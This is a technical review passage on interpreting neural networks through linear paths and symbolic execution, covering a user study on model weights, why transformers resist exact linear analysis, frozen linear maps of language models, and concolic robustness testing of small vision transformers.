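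**People can see a model's weights and still miss a mistake.** *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people, on how people use a linear model when they can see inside it. The model predicted the prices of New York apartments from either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and people either saw the weights or saw only the prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and, for nearly all of them, the same predictions. In the first two experiments, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

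People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw the weights of the eight-feature model were the worst, behind even people who saw no weights. This matters for linear paths because eight inputs is very few for a neural network. One of the eight weights may have confused people because it looked like an error. The model put a negative weight on the total number of rooms to correct for its overlap with the number of bedrooms.

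Seeing the weights didn't lead people to follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where they would have done better by simply accepting its predictions. It also made them worse at noticing a serious mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it set far too high a price on an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the weights stayed closer to this price than people who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then varied the procedure to find out why:

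| Experiment | People | Procedure | Were people who saw the weights worse at correcting the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | yes |
| 2 | 750 | prices scaled down to a typical US level | yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | people estimated every price before they saw the model | no significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | half the people saw a warning about the unusual rooms | yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

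People most likely overlooked the odd combination of rooms because they were busy with the weights. If so, the harm comes from how the information is presented, and warning people or having them make their own guess first can prevent it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the weights until a user asks for them.

The same study also shows how a linear formula can be useful. To design the misleading apartment, the researchers needed an input on which the model would fail, and they found one by looking at the weights. A weight of $350,000 per bathroom obviously gives the wrong price if one adds bathrooms and nothing else. They note that finding such an input would have been harder with a black box. So the weights helped experts find a weakness but hindered laypeople judging a series of apartments. Schlüter and Nolte have experts in mind, but the study didn't test how well experts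 do in general. It also covers only one model and one subject, and the researchers expect that other tasks could give other results.

### Asking questions instead of reading paths

The best reply to these objections is that nobody has to read the paths, because a program can analyse them and give a person the answer. This reply fits a claim in Schlüter's thesis that is more cautious than the one about intuition: a representation that emphasises control flow suits formal analysis better than one that emphasises data flow.

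A question about the seven-ReLU network shows how linearity helps. Suppose b stands for something that should never count against an applicant, such as income, and an auditor wants to know whether raising b can ever lower the output. On a path, this depends only on the sign of one weight. A program can go through the 13 formulas and look for a negative weight on b, and it finds exactly one, in −4b + 2. The conditions of that path describe a five-sided region with corners at

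(−1, 0.5), (1, 0.5), (3, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−3, 1.5).

Inside this region, each extra unit of b lowers the output by 4. Everywhere else, raising b raises the output or leaves it unchanged. The auditor learns this from one formula and one region, without looking at the other 12 paths. With a = 0, for example, the output falls from 0 to −10 as b rises from 0.5 to 3, then starts to rise again.

The answer is complete, and it would still be complete with 100,000 paths instead of 13. The comparisons between networks and the lists of inputs that belong to a class work on the same principle. They all work whether or not people find linear formulas intuitive, but the program must be able to build the tree, at least for the inputs in question, and the auditor must know what to ask. The auditor in the example would not have found a problem with *a*.

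When an exact answer is too long to read, as with the difference tree for the census network, Schlüter recommends two-dimensional slices for exploring a network's behaviour by intuition. People can see from a slice where the prediction changes without dealing with any weights. The linear paths make the slice exact, but people find it intuitive because it is a picture.

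## Which networks can be treated this way?

Symbolic execution gives exact linear paths for any network whose layers all compute piecewise linear functions. Many image classifiers meet this condition, but standard transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, don't. We can approximate a transformer with linear pieces or compute a linear map for a single text, but neither gives everything that a path of a ReLU network does.

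### Layers that fit exactly

In his thesis, Schlüter translates common types of layer into his small language of linear maps and if-statements. A ReLU adds one test per neuron. The other layers compare as follows:

| Layer | What it computes | Tests on each path |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | weighted sums of nearby pixels | none |
| Batch normalisation, after training | a fixed shift and scaling | none |
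| Leaky ReLU | x if x is positive, otherwise ax for a fixed a | one per neuron |
| ReLU6 | x, but never below 0 or above 6 | one or two per neuron |
| Hard sigmoid | 0 up to −3, then x/6 + 1/2, then 1 from 3 onwards | one or two per neuron |
| Max pooling | the largest value in each window of F × F pixels | F² − 1 per window |
| Argmax | the position of the largest of m scores | m − 1 |
| Residual connection | a layer's output plus its input | none of its own |

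Convolution adds no paths, but writing it as a matrix can take a lot of memory and computation. The first layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from the early 2010s, turns 150,528 input values into 279,936 outputs. Its matrix would have about 42 billion entries, although the layer has only 34,848 weights and each output depends on just 363 inputs. Schlüter points out that this problem arises even when we analyse a single image, so practical software uses a more compact calculation. Padding, which adds a margin around the image, involves different cases, but they depend on a pixel's position, not its value, so they don't split the execution into separate paths.

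Batch normalisation can be treated this way only after training. During training, it subtracts the average of the current batch of examples and divides by their standard deviation, and both values change with the batch. After training, it uses fixed values, and dividing by a fixed number is linear. Dropout sets random neurons to zero during training and does nothing afterwards.

A leaky ReLU needs the same test as an ordinary one, but it multiplies negative values by a small number such as 0.1 instead of setting them to zero. Every neuron therefore stays in the calculation, and the savings that Serra and colleagues found from inactive neurons disappear. Activations with more pieces add paths faster. Schlüter and Nolte's general rule turns a function with k pieces into an if-statement with k cases, so ten neurons with three pieces each have up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, compared with 1,024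 for ten ReLUs.

Max pooling and argmax compare the first value with the second, the larger of these with the third, and so on. A 2 × 2 window takes three comparisons, so pooling a 28 × 28 image, which has 196 such windows, takes 588. For a classifier with ten classes, argmax takes nine comparisons and can follow 2⁹ = 512 paths to only ten possible answers. Schlüter says that his version chooses the first class in a tie, but the tests as he writes them choose the last. This affects only inputs exactly on a boundary.

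Argmax can also replace the softmax at the end of many classifiers. Softmax turns scores x₁, …, xₘ into probabilities by the formula

eˣᵏ / (eˣ¹ + … + eˣᵐ).

The largest score always gets the largest probability, so the scores alone determine the predicted class. Someone who needs the probability itself still has to deal with the exponentials.

A residual connection is linear, but a naive translation creates many paths that no input can take. If h stands for everything before the layer g, the result is g(h) + h, which contains h twice. With p paths through h and q through g, running the two copies separately gives p²q combinations. At most pq of these are possible, because an input takes the same path through both copies of h. Schlüter adds variables to his language so that a program can calculate h once and reuse it.

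### Sequences of a fixed length

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and passes a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. A simple version calculates

hₜ = ReLU(Uxₜ + Whₜ₋₁ + b),

where xₜ is the element at step t. If the length is fixed, we can write out the steps one after another, which gives an ordinary network that uses the same weights several times. Ten ReLUs and 20 elements make 200 tests. Schlüter's loops must have a constant number of repetitions, so each sequence length needs its own program.

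The LSTM, a widely used recurrent design, is harder to split into linear paths. It has gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much of a stored value to keep. A hard sigmoid makes the gate piecewise linear, but the network then multiplies the gate by a value that also depends on the input. For an input x, the product can be (x/6 + 1/2)x, which contains x² and so isn't linear. Schlüter lists the LSTM as a supported operation, with restrictions, but doesn't show how to encode these products.

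### Why transformers don't fit

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers called an embedding. Its attention layers let each token take in information from others. From every token's numbers, a layer calculates three new lists with fixed linear maps: a query, a key and a value. It then does the following for each token:

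1. Multiply the token's query by the key of every available token, which gives each of those tokens a score.
2. Apply softmax to the scores to get weights that add up to 1.
3. Multiply each token's value by its weight and add up the results.

All three steps break the condition. The first and third each multiply two quantities that depend on the input, and the second uses exponentials and a division, so replacing softmax with a piecewise linear function would fix only the second step.

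Transformers also normalise values differently from the image networks above. Layer normalisation and its simpler variant RMSNorm calculate the scale from the current input, even after training. RMSNorm divides a list by its root mean square, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become about (0.85, 1.13). For two numbers, the result always lies on one circle. A linear map turns a straight line into a straight line or a point, and a circle contains no straight stretch. The output would therefore have to be constant on each linear piece, but it changes smoothly with the direction of the input, so no set of linear pieces can reproduce RMSNorm.

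The activation functions are another obstacle. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) lists them for three families of open-weight models: SwiGLU in Llama 3, GELU in Gemma 3 and Swish in Qwen 3. The usual form of Swish, also called SiLU, is x·σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). GELU has a similar shape. Both roughly resemble ReLU, but they are curved. SwiGLU multiplies a Swish value by a second weighted sum of the inputs, so it would contain a product even if ReLU replaced Swish.

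### Approximating the curves

Enough straight pieces can approximate a curve as closely as we like. Schlüter illustrates this for SiLU between −5 and 5, with two, three, four and eight pieces. He leaves curved functions like SiLU out of his list of supported operations because he doesn't analyse the approximation error, but he considers an approximation potentially acceptable if it comes with an error estimate.

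For a single neuron, a straight piece joining two points on the activation curve has an error of at most h²M/8, where h is the distance between the points along the x-axis and M is the largest absolute value of the curve's second derivative. For SiLU, M is 1/2, so the error is at most h²/16. Eight equal pieces between −5 and 5 are each 1.25 wide, so the error is at most about 0.1. Using 80 pieces reduces this limit to about 0.001. But ten neurons with 80 pieces each have up to 80¹⁰, or about 10¹⁹, combinations of pieces.

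Errors can also grow from layer to layer. Suppose the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights add up to 10. An error of 0.001 in the first layer can then shift a value in the second by 0.01. SiLU can multiply this by about 1.1, and approximating SiLU can add another 0.001, for a total of 0.012. After the third layer, the error can reach 0.133. In practice, many errors will partly cancel, but a proof must cover the case where they don't. The predicted class is certain only where the highest score leads by more than twice the maximum error in the scores.

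The hard sigmoid is also an approximation that differs from σ by up to 0.07. The paths are exact for a network trained with the hard sigmoid, but if engineers train with σ and substitute the hard sigmoid afterwards, they analyse a slightly different network.

Products can be approximated too, because

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4,

and a square is a curve in one variable. We could therefore approximate a whole transformer over a limited range of inputs. However, a single attention score with queries and keys of 128 numbers contains 128 products, each of which would need two such curves, and the model calculates a score for many pairs of tokens in every layer. The approach works in principle but makes path explosion far worse.

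### Freezing a model at one input

Golden's method of freezing a model's non-linear parts for one text avoids approximation. It works because each operation in these models has the form A(x)·x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input. For Swish, A(x) is σ(x). For attention, it contains the attention weights, and for normalisation, it contains the scaling factor. Golden fixes every A(x) at its value for the text and multiplies the resulting matrices together. This gives one matrix Jᵢ for each token, and the output is exactly

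y = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + … + Jₖxₖ,

where xᵢ is the embedding of token i.

SiLU shows what the method preserves. At x = 1, σ(1) is about 0.731, so the frozen function is 0.731x. The table compares it with the tangent, the line that has the curve's own slope at that point:

| Function | Value at x = 1 | Value at x = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 0.731 | 0.825 |
| Frozen: 0.731x | 0.731 | 0.804 |
| Tangent: 0.928x − 0.197 | 0.731 | 0.824 |

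Both lines are exact at x = 1. At 1.1 both have some error, but the tangent's is much smaller. In a ReLU network, a path's coefficients are also its gradient. With freezing, the two differ, because freezing ignores how σ(x) changes with x. At x = −2, the frozen slope is about 0.119, so the frozen line rises with x, but the actual output falls from −0.238 at −2 to −0.247 at −1.9. A frozen coefficient can therefore give the wrong sign for the effect of a small change.

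The coefficients also depend on which part we freeze. For the product xy at x = 2 and y = 3, freezing x gives 2y, and freezing y gives 3x. Both equal 6, but the first attributes all of it to y and the second to x. In attention, Golden freezes the weights and keeps the values variable, so his matrices show how a token's value contributes to the output, but not why that token has the weight it does. For SwiGLU, he freezes the Swish factor and keeps the other factor variable.

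### What the frozen matrices contain

With 64-bit numbers, the matrices reproduce the models' outputs with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, close to the limit of that precision. These results cover Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, with further models in an appendix. In an earlier version of the paper, Golden used less precise numbers, and the error was about 10⁻³ with 16 bits. That version also included a compressed Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

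The calculation takes about ten seconds for eight tokens in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The model represents each token with 3,072 numbers, so each matrix has about 9.4 million entries. The eight matrices together have about 75 million, too many to read directly. Golden therefore uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength called a singular value. He then looks for the tokens that best match the strongest directions.

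Given "The bridge out of Marin is the", the 3-billion-parameter Llama model predicts "most". The output directions match "most" and "first", and the input directions match words from the text such as "bridge" and "Marin". In the largest Qwen model, recognisable words about bridges and roads appear by layer 25. When the text is English, the secondary directions in a smaller Qwen model often match Chinese words. For "The broken", they include the Chinese words for vase, necklace and window.

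A few directions also dominate the matrices. Golden measures this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.06 in Llama and 1.01 in Qwen. The other directions may still matter. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1 has a stable rank of only 2, although 101 directions contribute to its output.

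Golden used a matrix from one text to change how a model continues another. He took the matrix from a middle layer as the model processed "The Golden Gate" and mixed its effect into the model's response to "Here is a painting of the". A Qwen model then continued the sentence with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. He reports one example for each of three models, including a Gemma model whose continuation described a made-up Broadway show about the bridge. The examples suggest that the matrices carry some of the text's meaning, but they don't show how reliably the method works.

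Golden calls his maps "pointwise" linear because each holds for only one input. He considers this less of a problem for language models, since their inputs are sequences of tokens and nobody needs to know what happens between two tokens. That is fair for tiny changes to the numbers, but people often want to know how the output would change if one word were different, and the frozen map can't be relied on to predict that. The new text has its own map, and there is no path condition for finding which texts share one. Computing a map for every text isn't feasible either, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁴⁰ texts of eight tokens.

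The research company Arcadia Science (2025) reviewed this line of work and traced it back to networks made only of ReLUs and linear layers without biases. In companion studies, the company applied the method to models of gene expression and models of how genes relate to visible traits.

### Two meanings of "path"

Golden builds on *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), in which Elhage and colleagues also describe paths through a network, but in a different sense. Their paths are routes through a transformer's components. Each attention layer adds its result to its input, so a model with two attention layers computes

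(1 + A₂)(1 + A₁) = 1 + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁,

if A₁ and A₂ stand for the layers' effects with the attention weights held fixed. The four terms are four paths: one skips both layers, two go through one layer each, and the last goes through both. With 12 attention heads per layer, which work side by side, there are 1 + 12 + 12 + 144 = 169 paths.

Every text uses all these paths, and the model adds up their contributions. But in symbolic execution, each input follows exactly one program path, whose formula gives the whole output. Elhage and colleagues' paths are more like the chains of active neurons within a single program path that together produce one coefficient. The expansion into components can show which parts of a transformer produced an output, but it doesn't divide the inputs into regions, and it is linear only after we fix the attention weights. Golden notes that Elhage and colleagues studied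 small attention-only models without normalisation.

### Regions where one token wins

Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, look for flat-sided regions inside attention itself. They divide the attention scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. As the temperature approaches zero, the token with the highest score gets all the weight. If the keys are fixed, comparing two tokens' scores gives a linear inequality in the query, so the possible queries fall into convex regions, each with one highest-scoring token.

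At normal temperatures, softmax gives the highest-scoring token the most weight, but the others also get some. With two tokens and a temperature of 1, the higher-scoring token gets 73% of the weight if its score is 1 higher and 99.3% if it is 5 higher. Su and Liu prove that the difference from the zero-temperature limit shrinks exponentially with distance from the boundaries. The approximation is poor near a boundary, and it also assumes fixed keys, although changing a text normally changes its keys.

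Even the simplified model has an enormous number of possible regions. For N tokens, H heads per layer, L layers and d numbers per token, Su and Liu find that the maximum number of regions grows in proportion to N^(L·min(H, d − 1)). With 100 tokens, eight heads, six layers and d above 8, that expression equals 100⁴⁸, or 10⁹⁶. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) argues that counting regions doesn't make a model interpretable, so it links each region to a concept and tracks how concepts move between regions instead. Black and colleagues similarly looked for meaning in groups of regions.

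### Concolic testing of small transformers

Hong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, adapted concolic execution to transformers that classify small colour photographs. They rewrote attention in plain Python so that PyCT, an existing testing tool, could follow each calculation. PyCT reverses one path condition at a time and uses a solver to look for an image that follows the new path. It stops when the label changes, no conditions remain or time runs out.

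The solver can't handle exponentials of unknowns, so the tool replaces the input of each exponential with its actual value in the current run. The attention weights then become constants in the solver's formulas, much like Golden's frozen weights. The formulas are therefore approximate, and a solution may not follow the intended path. Hong and colleagues run every candidate image through the original model, so each label change they report does occur in that model.

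Hong and colleagues tested three small transformers and two convolutional networks, on 500 network-image pairs in total. The tool could change only one input value and had 15 minutes per pair. It changed the label in 60% of cases, compared with 15% for an evolutionary search without access to the networks' internals. In a separate test on a two-layer transformer, they had the tool start with the conditions linked to the most influential neurons. This raised the success rate only from 56% to 60%, but it roughly halved the median attack time.

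These results show that the search can find errors in a small transformer without dividing its computation exactly into paths. A failed search proves less than it would in a ReLU network, where it rules out every permitted change on the path. With the attention weights held constant, the solver may reject a condition that some permitted image satisfies.
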